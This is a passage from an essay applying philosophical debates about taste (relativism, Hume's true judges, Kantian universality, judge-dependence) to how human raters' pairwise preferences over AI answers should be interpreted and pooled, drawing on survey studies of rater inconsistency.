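Evers objects to relativism on different grounds. With the formal method, we can make truth relative to anything, so we could make "smoking causes cancer" true relative to the state of someone's hair. That would be nonsense, because hair has nothing to do with whether smoking causes cancer. Relativists therefore have to explain why standards make a difference to evaluative claims. They can't say that the claims are about standards, since that is contextualism. So they have to say that "A is better" describes how things are without mentioning anyone's standard, and yet that whether things are that way depends on a standard.

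Evers finds four faults with such states of affairs:

- Facts about value that don't consist in a relation to anyone's responses or rules would be unlike anything else we know of.
- They would come and go with the judge, although the judge is no part of them.
- They would explain nothing. Ana has a standard and sorts answers by it, which already accounts for her vote. We gain nothing by adding that her standard creates a fact about A, which she then perceives.
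- Relativists themselves think that the world apart from judges contains no values, so there is nothing there for the claim to describe.

If no such facts exist, "A is better" and "B is better" are both false by every standard. Relativists would then have failed to preserve the truth of both verdicts, as they wanted to do.

One reply is that being better is just a function that takes a world and a standard and returns the things that rank higher. The table of scores for Ana and Ben describes part of such a function, and few people find functions mysterious. Evers answers that a function can represent a property without being that property, just as a graph of an object's temperature is not its temperature. Someone with no sense of taste could learn exactly which foods the function for "tasty" returns and still not know what tastiness is.

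Wright thinks that relativists can escape the objection, but that doing so has a drawback. One way is to suppose that there are many worlds of value, with each standard creating its own evaluative facts. He compares this with a view of the future associated with Aristotle, on which a prediction of a sea battle is not yet true while the future is open, but becomes true once the ships are fighting, because the world has gained a new fact. Similarly, A would be better in Ana's world and worse in Ben's, and each verdict would describe its own world correctly. But then Ana and Ben would no more disagree than two people who say that it is raining in Edinburgh and that it is dry in Timbuktu. Carol Rovane, who has developed such a view, accepts that it gives up genuine disagreement.

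The other way is to deny that evaluative claims represent facts. Wright argues that MacFarlane has to do this. If some fact about A were enough by itself to make "A is better" true, the claim's truth would not depend on a standard. If the fact were that A meets Ana's standard, Ben could accept it without giving up his own verdict. So the claim represents neither kind of fact, and Evers's demand for strange facts no longer applies.

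However, Wright thinks that if evaluative claims don't represent facts, relative truth is unnecessary. People turn to relativism because they doubt that there are objective facts about value, and this view already accommodates that doubt. We can still call Ana's verdict "true", but only as a way of endorsing it. A relativist could respond that this thin notion of truth doesn't explain why nobody can consistently accept both "A is better" and "A is not better". Evers raises that difficulty for expressivists, and relativists can avoid it if their notion of truth is more substantial. But then they must again explain what makes the verdict true.

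Wright proposes instead to look at what people gain by saying "this is delicious" when they could say "I like it". Drawing on his work with Ferrari, he lists four considerations that can defeat the stronger statement and leave the weaker one standing:

- The speaker's reactions vary from one occasion to the next.
- Other people don't share them.
- A more important value overrides them. Most of an audience laughed as the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain, until they realised that he was having a heart attack.
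- Something has distorted them, such as the taste of strong toothpaste.

On this account, people use the stronger statement to present a reaction as one that others can share and rely on. Wright proposes this only for basic taste, so applying it to explanations or code goes beyond the proposal. If it does apply, the 38 votes for B count against saying that A is better, because they show that many people don't share the reaction. Even a unanimous vote would leave other objections open, since all 100 raters could enjoy a charming answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

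### Judge-dependence

Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, sets aside the dispute about truth and asks when it is correct for someone to apply a concept. He defines a judge-dependent concept as one that a person can correctly apply to an object if and only if that person is disposed to respond to it in a certain way under favourable conditions. For "funny" the response is amusement, and for "beautiful" it is a kind of pleasure. Someone who calls jokes funny although they never amuse her, even when she is rested and attentive, hasn't grasped the concept. Philosophers who reject relative truth can also accept that some concepts work this way, by saying that different people make different claims with the same concept.

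People need not disagree about how to apply a judge-dependent concept. Kölbel thinks that "red" is judge-dependent, but that the concept requires competent judges in good conditions to agree. He sees no such requirement for beauty. He also contrasts his rule with one on which an ideal judge's response decides the matter for everyone. Your own pleasure in an object gives you a reason to seek it out, but an ideal judge's pleasure does so only if you resemble that judge or have some reason to share the judge's preferences.

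Under this rule, as under contextualism, a tired rater can misapply her own standard, so a relativist who adopts the rule does not have to accept every vote as true by the voter's standard.

Under this rule, each person's own responses decide what is correct for that person, so it is puzzling that people treat some judges as experts. Kölbel answers by separating three things we might admire in a judge. She may reliably reach verdicts that match her own considered responses. She may be good at noticing the features that cause such responses, like a cook who can taste how a dish was prepared. Or she may have taste that we approve of. The ability to notice features is useful even to people with different tastes. A programmer who sees that a program will delete Ana's photographs can help her, whatever style of code he likes. But Kölbel points out that we can't simply adopt the verdicts of a judge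 who is reliably right by her own standard unless we tend to respond in similar ways.

### What the 62 votes show

Kölbel makes this point about individual judges, and what follows is an inference from it about crowds. If all 100 raters share a standard and tend to apply it correctly, the 62 votes for A are evidence that A is better by that standard. If raters have different standards, the votes are evidence of how common those standards are.

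A simple model connects the two cases. Suppose that each rater has a standard that favours A or one that favours B, and that every rater has the same probability, e, of misapplying it. Let x be the share whose standard favours A. Votes for A come from people in this group who judge correctly and from people in the other group who make a mistake, so

0.62 = x(1 - e) + (1 - x)e

and therefore

x = (0.62 - e) / (1 - 2e)

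Ignoring the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 raters, the result depends heavily on how often people make mistakes:

| Probability that a rater misapplies their own standard | Share of raters whose standard favours A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 38% | 100% |

In the top row, every vote is true by the standard of the person who cast it, including the 38 for B. In the bottom row, everyone's standard favours A, so the 38 votes for B are errors. The vote total is the same in both rows, so a relativist can't tell from the total which situation the developer is in, and adding more raters would not help.

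People can also draw different conclusions from the same votes. Suppose that 10 per cent of votes are mistakes and Ben's standard favours B. The 62 votes for A give him little reason to change his mind, because most of them come from people with another standard. He should reconsider if he learns that raters who share his standard mostly chose A, since that would suggest that he had misapplied it. Someone from the same population who has read neither answer and doesn't know how her standard compares with other people's can infer a 65 per cent chance that A is better by her standard.

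The Bradley-Terry calculation gives A a lead of 0.49 in strength. If standards differ, this number describes the mix of raters. If the share of raters whose standard favours A fell from 65 to 35 per cent and the error rate stayed the same, A would receive 38 votes and its lead would become -0.49. A developer could cause this reversal just by hiring different raters, without either answer changing or any rater changing their mind.

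A contextualist could use the same model and get the same figures. Contextualists and relativists disagree about whether Ben's verdict contradicts Ana's, but that doesn't affect the estimate of how many people are like each of them. Whether the raters share a standard matters much more to someone using the pooled rating. If they don't, a relativist can call the 62 right and the 38 wrong only relative to a particular standard. A developer who trains one model to give everyone answers like A is choosing which people to serve, and needs a reason beyond the votes for siding with the majority.

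## The objectivist view that raters can be wrong about quality

Objectivists hold that whether one answer is better than another does not depend on who is judging. So unless A and B are equally good, either the 62 raters who chose A or the 38 who chose B were wrong. This is easy to accept when a program crashes or a date is wrong, but harder when the outputs are poems. The classic attempt to explain how someone can be wrong even about poetry is David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*.

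### True judges

Hume starts from two common views that seem to conflict. The first is that taste is a matter of feeling. On this view, a feeling of pleasure can't be false the way an opinion can, because it doesn't refer to anything beyond itself, so a thousand people can have different feelings about one object and all be right. The second is that some preferences are absurd. Anyone who thought the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton would seem to Hume as badly wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

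Hume notices that people treat all tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, but forget this principle when the works are far apart. The same goes for AI outputs. Few readers would insist that there is a right answer about which of two competent goldfish poems is better, but a rater who preferred a page of random letters to either poem would seem to have misjudged.

Hume argues that people are similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly all of them if nothing interferes. A man with a fever does not trust his sense of taste, and haste, ignorance or a grudge against the author can similarly keep a reader from feeling what a poem would otherwise make him feel.

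Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom. Hume says the kinsmen would still have tasted what others missed if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to prove.

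Hume calls this ability delicacy, and it is one of five marks of what he calls a true judge:

- **Delicacy.** The judge notices small qualities that please or displease, even when they are mixed with many others.
- **Practice.** She knows the kind of work well and reads an important piece more than once. The first reading is hurried, and some florid writing pleases at first but soon palls.
- **Comparison.** She has seen better and worse examples. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire their bright colours.
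- **Freedom from prejudice.** She sets aside her feelings about the author and reads as a member of the intended audience would.
- **Good sense.** She understands how the parts fit together and how well the work serves its purpose, such as persuading in a speech or instructing in a history.

Hume concludes that the joint verdict of such judges is "the true standard of taste and beauty". A rater who skims two unfamiliar answers once before choosing one is far from being one of these judges.

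Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, explains why Hume's standard requires a joint verdict from several judges. Hume accepts that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which age has the best taste. If one true judge sides with Ana against Ben, the judge may simply share Ana's temperament. As more judges side with Ana, it becomes harder for Ben to claim that the difference is blameless. On this reading, agreement among the judges shows that the dispute has a right answer.

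Shelley also argues that true judges are ideal figures who are never wrong. Even the kinsmen fell short, because each noticed one flavour and missed the other. In Cervantes's version they only report what they taste, but Hume has each say the wine would be good without the one flavour he noticed, which is false because the other flavour would remain. Other scholars think Hume had real critics in mind. A developer can hire only real people, whose agreement may come from a shared blind spot.

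### The charge of circularity

Hume's standard is useless unless we can recognise the judges. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's summary of the problem: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. A company would reason in the same circle if it hired raters for preferring the answers its staff thought good, then cited their ratings as proof that the answers were good.

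Hume replies that whether someone has the marks is a question of fact. Windsor thinks this works for four of them. We can find out whether a person reasons well or holds a grudge without first deciding which paintings are good, and practice and comparison only require having seen enough works, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder because a delicate judge notices the qualities that naturally please or displease, and we seem to need good judges to tell us which qualities those are. Finding the key showed that the kinsmen could detect leather, but not that a taste of leather makes wine worse.

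Windsor's solution is what commentators call the test of time. Homer pleased people in ancient Athens and still pleased people in eighteenth-century London, and we can observe this without knowing who the true judges are. Critics can study works that last to work out general rules about which features please, then use those rules to identify who has delicacy.

Windsor imagines two friends in the National Gallery arguing over which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. If the other agrees that figures should be in proportion but had not noticed the hand, she has some evidence that her friend sees more than she does. Several such cases would be stronger evidence. Rules like this have exceptions, however, and poor proportion would not count against a cubist painting.

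This removes the circularity, but the test of time is slow and sometimes wrong. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and that critics did not rediscover him until the early twentieth. Hume also has to explain why these five marks are the right ones, and he says that everyone approves of them. Windsor doubts this because people may appreciate some dance music best when drunk, and the critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them for long.

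Windsor therefore suggests there may be several "worlds" of taste, each with its own shared responses and qualified judges. Raters could then be wrong about a sonnet by the standards of people who read sonnets. But if two worlds disagree about the same poem, an objectivist who accepts this revision has little to say against a relativist.

Developers cannot wait centuries to find out which answers last, but for some outputs they can test the raters directly. They can plant a bug in a program, like the key in the cask, and see which raters find it. Unlike in the story of the wine, everyone can also agree on why the bug is a fault, because the program doesn't do what it was supposed to do.

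### The demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant argued that someone who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement, "just as if it were objective". By contrast, someone who says that Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*.

The speaker is demanding agreement, not predicting it, so she may know that many people will disagree and still think that they ought to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) concludes that the majority can be wrong about beauty but not about food. Good cooks know what will taste good, but they are right only relative to normal palates. If the 100 raters had been tasting wine, a large enough poll of the same kind would settle which wine was nicer for people like them, but no poll of any size would settle which of two poems was more beautiful.

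Collins, in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, turns Kant's idea into a rule about when a person may call something beautiful. She must have taken pleasure in it, and the pleasure must not depend on anything peculiar to her. A man who calls the film *Tokyo Story* beautiful breaks this rule if he has only read the critics' polls, or if the film moved him only because it reminded him of his own elderly parents. His claim may still be true. Under this rule, a rater who likes a goldfish poem only because she once kept goldfish should not call it beautiful, though she may say that she prefers it.

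Ordinary people may not make the demand Kant describes. Cova and Pain (2012) asked people directly about correctness in judgments of beauty, and took their answers as evidence that they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people often describe their own practice badly, like beginning philosophy students who say all moral views are equally correct and then condemn anyone who disagrees. That is a reasonable caution about questionnaires, but it also makes Kant's claim hard to test, because a defender can discount whatever people say about it.

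### Two kinds of objective quality

An objectivist can mean two things by saying that A is better whoever judges it. She may mean that A's superiority is independent of all responses, as the height of a molehill is. Or she may mean that A is disposed to please suitable judges. Hume compares beauty with colour. We call the colour that a thing has in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, although he thought that colour exists only in the senses. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. Applied to ratings, the account is:

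A is better than B if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would prefer A to B.

This differs from contextualism because the same judges determine quality for everyone. Ana can be wrong about A even if she would like it in all circumstances, since she may not be a suitable judge. Both kinds of objectivist can also explain why people think their taste has improved since they were young and that some of their earlier judgments were mistaken.

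On the response-dependent account, all 100 raters could be wrong because they were tired or knew too little, but suitable judges in suitable conditions could not be, because their preference is what makes A better. On the objectivist account, quality is independent of responses, so even those judges could be wrong in preferring A, for example if it has a security flaw that no expert would ever find.

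Hume accepted neither account in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he thought that verdicts of taste are neither true nor false, so even the worst critic says nothing false. We get objectivism from his essay only if we add that a verdict is true when it matches the verdict that true judges would give.

The comparison with colour also has a weak point, because calling a poem beautiful partly recommends it, whereas calling ice cold does not. A defender of response-dependence must therefore explain why ordinary readers should care about what would please better judges. Kölbel's point that another person's pleasure matters to you only if you resemble that person applies here too. Quality that is independent of all responses would be binding on everyone without this difficulty. This view requires nothing strange in the case of a program that deletes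 files, but for beauty it requires a property in the world that many philosophers find extravagant.

### Whether objectivism makes raters unreliable

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that if deliciousness and funniness were wholly objective, most of us would have to be taste-blind or humour-blind, much as some people are colour-blind. Davies, in *Using “not tasty” at the Dinner Table*, sets out the fuller argument that MacFarlane gave in 2014:

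1. People who have tried a food call it "tasty" if its flavour pleases them and "not tasty" if it doesn't.
2. People differ widely in which flavours please them.
3. If objectivism is true, whether a food is tasty doesn't depend on anyone's idiosyncratic tastes.

If objectivism is true, then a great many people are wrong about what is tasty, and everyone judges tastiness by an obviously unreliable method. MacFarlane thinks it implausible that people would rely on such a method, so he rejects objectivism.

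The argument would apply to ratings such as the votes for A and B. Suppose that all 100 raters picked the answer they liked, and that one answer is objectively better. Choosing this way was right 62 times if the better answer is A, but only 38 times if it is B, which is fewer than the 50 expected from tossing coins.

An objectivist could accept this conclusion. Davies mentions a 2016 paper in which Hirvonen argues that it is not implausible for people to be systematically mistaken about taste. Davies himself argues against the first premise, using a case in which disliking a food is not enough to justify calling it "not tasty".

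In a study of Australian family dinners, Greishaber (1997) found that some families require people to eat what is on their plate whether or not they like it. Someone at such a table who says "This is not tasty" as an excuse for leaving food has to be ready to say what is wrong with it. The excuse fails if they just don't like the food, but it may succeed if the pastry is soggy, which doesn't depend on who likes it. Davies compares "tasty" with "red". A colour-blind person who sees red things as brown is not entitled to call them brown, though he can say that they look brown to him.

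A critic might say that the diners are only being polite. Davies replies that keeping quiet about a real fault to avoid giving offence differs from keeping quiet because you know there is no fault. A better objection is that somebody's tastes must have established the norm that pastry should be dry. Davies accepts that this may be true, but thinks people's subjective states could equally help to set the standard for what counts as a red apple. If that made "not tasty" subjective, it would make "red" subjective too, and MacFarlane wants to treat the two differently.

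Davies's conclusion covers only "not tasty", and only at some dinner tables. He concedes that MacFarlane's argument seems plausible for someone who bites into an apple alone and mutters "tasty". The contrast is still useful for ratings, because developers can choose which situation to put raters in. A rater who only clicks is like the person with the apple, while one who must write down what is wrong with the answer she rejected is closer to the diner, and someone else can check what she writes.

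### Which parts of quality raters can be wrong about

One answer can have several kinds of merit, and objectivism is more plausible for some than for others. Ana, who requested a program to sort her holiday photographs, might also have asked for a short explanation that a beginner could follow.

| Part of the answer's quality | What could show that a rater was wrong | Does it depend on anyone's responses? |
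|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness of the explanation | Checking its claims against the program and the computer's documentation | No |
| Working code | Running the program on a copy of the folder | No, once it is clear what the program should do |
| Fitness for the stated purpose | Watching beginners try to follow the explanation | Partly, but on beginners' responses and not the rater's |
| Prose style | The joint verdict of practised readers, where they have one | Largely |

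The objectivist view is strongest for facts and code. If a program deletes forty photographs that the user wanted to keep, a rater who calls it good because its explanation is charming is mistaken, even if every other rater agrees. But someone still has to specify what the program is for, because deleting duplicate photographs is a fault in some programs and the purpose of others.

Fitness for a purpose is objective in a different way, because it can depend on how particular people respond. When the chemist and the twelve-year-old prefer different explanations of why ice floats, an objectivist will ask whose question it was. If the child asked it, the chemist who votes for the answer about hydrogen bonds has misjudged which answer suits the purpose. Hume similarly says that a critic reading a speech from another country must put herself in the position of its intended audience.

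Style leaves the most room for raters to differ without being wrong. Hume counts a liking for concise or ornate prose among the preferences that no standard can decide, though he thinks it an error to approve of one style and condemn all the rest. But some faults of style aren't a matter of temperament. If the explanation tells Ana to "move the folder next to the file and delete it", a rater who doesn't notice that "it" is ambiguous has missed a fault.

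Even if raters can be wrong about each part of an output's quality, there may be no fact about which output is better overall, because Ana and Ben can still weigh the parts differently. A stated purpose sometimes settles the weights. Ana wanted to keep her photographs, so no amount of charm makes up for losing them. But someone who types only "Tell me about Lisbon" has given little basis for ranking one accurate answer above another. A person can reasonably be an objectivist about Ana's program but not about the two best answers on Lisbon.

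### What objectivism requires of pooling

If raters can be wrong, developers need to know how the raters decided as well as how many chose each answer. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters ran both programs, saw that A deleted photographs and B didn't, and all chose B. The other 80 only read the answers, and 62 of them chose A. The total is 62 to 38, and the Bradley-Terry formula still gives A a lead of 0.49. That score accurately reflects the votes, but it puts the program that deletes photographs ahead of the one that works.

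The simplest remedy is to give all 100 raters the time and means to check the outputs. They need a place to run code, and sources for factual claims with enough time to read them. They also need to read prose at least twice, since Hume warns that a first reading can mislead even a good judge.

Developers can also choose raters by testing them on answers with known faults, and train them by showing them a wide range of good and bad work. How much better expert raters do in practice is an empirical question. Raters who learn a company's rubric will tend to agree with each other whether or not the rubric describes good answers, so their agreement would partly reflect the company's opinion. Tests with planted bugs avoid this problem, but they measure only how well a rater finds bugs.

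Hume observes that many people who would miss a fine stroke by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out. Similarly, if one of the 20 raters who ran the programs had told the other 80 about the deleted photographs, many of those 80 would probably have changed their votes. Developers could collect votes before and after raters see each other's reasons. The later votes would be better informed but no longer independent, which affects how much their agreement proves.

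Finally, developers have to allow for errors that most raters share. The usual way of pooling votes assumes that errors are random, so that with enough votes the majority will be right. Although this can look objectivist, nothing in objectivism supports the assumption. The 62 people who chose A made the same mistake for the same reason, and more votes of the same kind would not correct it, just as they would not correct the bias towards the answer on the left. An objectivist who knows about the deleted photographs should overrule them. She would have no such reason to overrule anyone if both programs worked and the raters, after reading carefully, disagreed only about whether the explanation should be brisk or chatty.

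## What raters take the question to mean, and how stable their answers are

When Ana votes for answer A, she may be reporting what she liked, applying her own standard, or trying to identify the answer that really is better. The three views of ratings differ on which she is doing. Researchers have collected evidence on this question, first about beauty and more recently about AI outputs.

### Whether people think a verdict of beauty can be wrong

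In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Cova, Olivola and colleagues asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful. They then asked them to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all, and to choose the best description of the situation.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One of you is correct and the other is not | 7% | Objectivism |
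| Both of you are correct | 41% | Contextualism or relativism |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness here | 52% | Pure expressivism |

The answers match the philosophical accounts only loosely. A relativist of MacFarlane's kind could choose the first answer, because by her own standard the other person's claim is false. Still, the first answer was the least popular in every region, chosen by between 5 per cent of respondents in Europe and 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. The people who chose it were also less sure of themselves. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia, 54 per cent of respondents said that both people were correct, while in South America 69 per cent said that neither was.

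These results are hard to reconcile with Kant's claim that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands everyone's agreement. Cova and Pain's earlier study also gave evidence against that claim, but it covered only 80 students in Paris.

The wording may have lowered the first figure. In the scenario, the other person says that he does not *find* the thing beautiful, and reporting his own reaction does not contradict anyone. To check this, Cova and colleagues gave 214 Americans one of two new scenarios. When two people disagreed about whether a distant tower was round, 70 per cent of respondents said that one was correct and the other was not. When one person said "I find this painting very beautiful" and the other did not find it so, only 13 per cent gave that answer. Another 103 people read a version in which one person said "This painting is beautiful" and the other denied it, and the figure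 rose to 23 per cent.

The method is imperfect, since 30 per cent of people would not say that one person was right even about the shape of a tower. But correcting for this would still leave responses about beauty far from those about shape. The difference between 13 and 23 per cent also suggests that developers may get different kinds of judgment depending on whether they ask raters which answer they prefer or which is better.

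A defender of Kant can still point out that people argue about films, trust critics and accuse each other of bad taste. Cova and colleagues think these habits have other explanations. Someone who argues about a film may be trying to change a friend's attitude, and someone who calls a liking for racist jokes bad taste may be objecting to what it reveals about a person's character. These explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't test them.

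### Picking out "the beautiful one"

Liao and Meskin (2017), in *Aesthetic Adjectives*, studied how people use evaluative words, without asking for their opinions about correctness. They showed people two objects and asked for, say, "the long one", which implies that exactly one of them is long. With two blocks of different lengths, 97 per cent picked the longer one, because people readily move the cut-off for "long" to fit the objects they see. With two spotted discs, only 10 per cent picked out "the spotted one", and most people objected that both discs were spotted.

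The results for "beautiful" fell in between. Participants saw two versions of a man's face, one less symmetrical than the other, and 44 per cent picked out a beautiful one. Three further experiments found similar patterns for "ugly" and "elegant", using objects that included cars, sunflowers and abstract sculptures.

In a second task in these experiments, which is closer to pairwise rating, Liao and Meskin asked which of two objects was uglier. 37 per cent of participants would not choose between two faces, 23 per cent between two sunflowers and 13 per cent between two cars. Almost everyone would say which of two objects was longer. Some of those who declined may still have had a preference, because one of the options was that neither object was ugly. But a rater who is offered only A and B has to choose one, so the developer records a preference whether or not she had one.

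Each experiment had only 40 or 50 participants, all recruited online in the United States, and Liao and Meskin do not claim to know what caused the pattern. People who agreed with the proverb that taste is beyond dispute were no more likely to refuse, so that belief does not seem to be the cause. Perhaps "beautiful" covers several scales and some participants could not tell which one to use. This explanation fits "elegant" less well, because that word seems to have fewer meanings but gave similar results.

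### What usage can settle

Evidence about usage can show what raters believe they are doing, but not what quality is, because people can be wrong to think it objective and wrong to think it a matter of taste. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people project values onto the world and mistake them for features of it, so even universal belief in objective beauty would not have persuaded him that it exists. Likewise, Cova and colleagues say that they have not refuted objectivism about beauty, but only removed the argument that it best explains why people regard judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect for everyone. A program that deletes Ana's photographs would do so even if all 100 raters thought that a program's merits were a matter of taste.

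How raters understand the question affects how a vote count should be interpreted. If most raters comparing poems about goldfish think that neither side of a disagreement can be correct, a developer who treats the minority as mistaken wrongly assumes that the raters were trying to give a correct answer. This concern assumes that each rater had a preference to report.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on research on opinion surveys to argue that many ratings do not record a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers close to random. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later experiments showed that people who do have views often form them on the spot. For example, someone may choose A over B yet give B the higher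 score when rating each one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked to AI models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four kinds.

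| Kind of response | What it is | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
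| Measurement artifact | The score comes from carelessness, confusion or a faulty question | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, although it may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A person with a fully settled preference would give the same answer at different times and under different wordings of the question. Her answer would also fit her related attitudes and predict what she does.

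On the satisfaction view, both Kanye West scores can be accurate, because the rater may have liked the reply's balance on one occasion and found it evasive on another. An objectivist will say that at least one score was wrong, since the reply had not changed. The greeting is a problem for all three views. If the rater had no attitude to it, her scores were not based on a liking, a standard or the quality of the reply.

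However, the classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible reason for anyone to prefer such a reply, so it is no surprise that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that group. The different scores for the greeting could also reflect the replies shown with it. People in PRISM scored up to four replies to an opening prompt together, so the same greeting might deserve 100 beside three bad replies and 10 beside three better ones. The 44 cases also include only people whose scores had changed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all of PRISM's ratings.

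### How inconsistent raters are

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is by comparing the scores that one person gave to similar items. In their main result for PRISM, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 pairs, and 55 per cent of them differed by that much. The 20 per cent figure is safer, because the larger set may include different models' replies to the same prompt. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, most of which open with several replies, and pairing those replies with each other would produce roughly 44,000 pairs. If the check included such pairs, much of the 55 per cent consists of people scoring a good reply higher than a bad one.

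Their second dataset is PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of 673 comparisons, or 36 per cent, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other, so raters had good reason to score them differently.

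The three pairs judged equivalent are a better test. On these, 71 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably have noticed a difference the researcher missed.

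In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were random error around a shared verdict, the two halves should have had similar averages.

But Ghafouri and colleagues judged consistency only by how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with a random selection of that rater's scores. They used language models to sort the requests into themes. Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm about 90, while another gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater counts as less consistent, although she may have read the requests more carefully. The 18.6 per cent figure shows that many verdicts depend on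 which raters a developer keeps, but it does not show that the removed raters had no real views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping such raters leads to better reward models.

### Whether a better model of noise is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of response need different remedies, and that a single noise term would hide these differences. In their view, developers should discard or give less weight to non-attitudes, ask better questions when people construct preferences on the spot, and repair the task when it confuses people. They accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They also accept that developers could extend the Bradley-Terry model with a term for each rater's reliability, or for the effects of wording and position, which a statistician might say makes a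 new theory of preferences unnecessary.

In the vote on A and B, raters with no preference could make A's lead look smaller or larger than it is among the other raters. Suppose that 20 of the 100 raters have no preference and click at random, 10 on each answer. The other 80 then split 52 to 28, and A's lead in strength among them is 0.62, more than the 0.49 calculated from all the votes. If the 20 raters instead always click on the left, where A happened to be, the other 80 split 42 to 38, and A's lead among them is only 0.10.

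A statistical model cannot distinguish these cases from one vote per person, however many terms it has. A second round of voting would help:

- If 80 people have firm preferences and 20 click at random, about 10 people in 100 will change their vote.
- If everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 62 times in 100, about 47 will change.
- If 20 people always click on the left, all 20 will change when A and B swap places.

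With data of this kind, a richer model can do much of what Ghafouri and colleagues want. A model that includes a group of raters who click at random would in effect ignore their votes. Bias in one direction can also be managed once its cause is known, as Arena showed when it corrected for the effect of an answer appearing on the left. The more serious problem is that in most of the widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, and a better model cannot make up for that.

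### Raters whose state changes

Asking a rater the same question twice would not reveal her bias if she were in the same state both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish lasting differences between raters, such as their backgrounds and beliefs, from a rater's state, meaning her mood, attention and self-control while she works. If a fraction f of votes come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing A by δ, then A's share rises by f × δ. If f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points, so a vote that split 62 to 38 would have split 59 to 41 if no raters had been in that state.

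When people rate under shared conditions, their judgments can be correlated, which makes a large group less informative than the same number of independent raters. In one illustration, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly favour answers that offer comfort first and advice later the longer they are exposed to distressing material. A company could test this by checking whether raters' choices change during a work session or after a run of disturbing prompts, controlling for differences in topic, instructions and models. The evidence that such material causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, so it is not yet known whether raters who compare AI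 outputs change in this way.

### Different readings of "helpful"

A rater can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

Suppose a user writes that she has lost her family photographs. One answer explains how to recover deleted files. The other sympathises with her and suggests that relatives may have copies. Ana takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses the first answer, while Ben takes it to mean supportive and chooses the second. Each would make the same choice again next week, so checking each rater's consistency would not reveal a problem. They may even agree on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

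In the earlier case, Ana and Ben agreed on what they were judging but gave different weight to friendliness and thoroughness. Here the pooled rating combines answers to two different questions. A contextualist would expect this, because contextualists think the standard behind "better" can vary with the speaker. For an objectivist, it means that two raters can vote opposite ways without either being wrong.

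Developers can find out how raters interpret a criterion such as "helpful" by interviewing them, or by checking whether groups of raters who agree on most items diverge on particular ones. They can also replace "helpful" with something narrower, such as "more likely to get the photographs back", and see whether the disagreement disappears.

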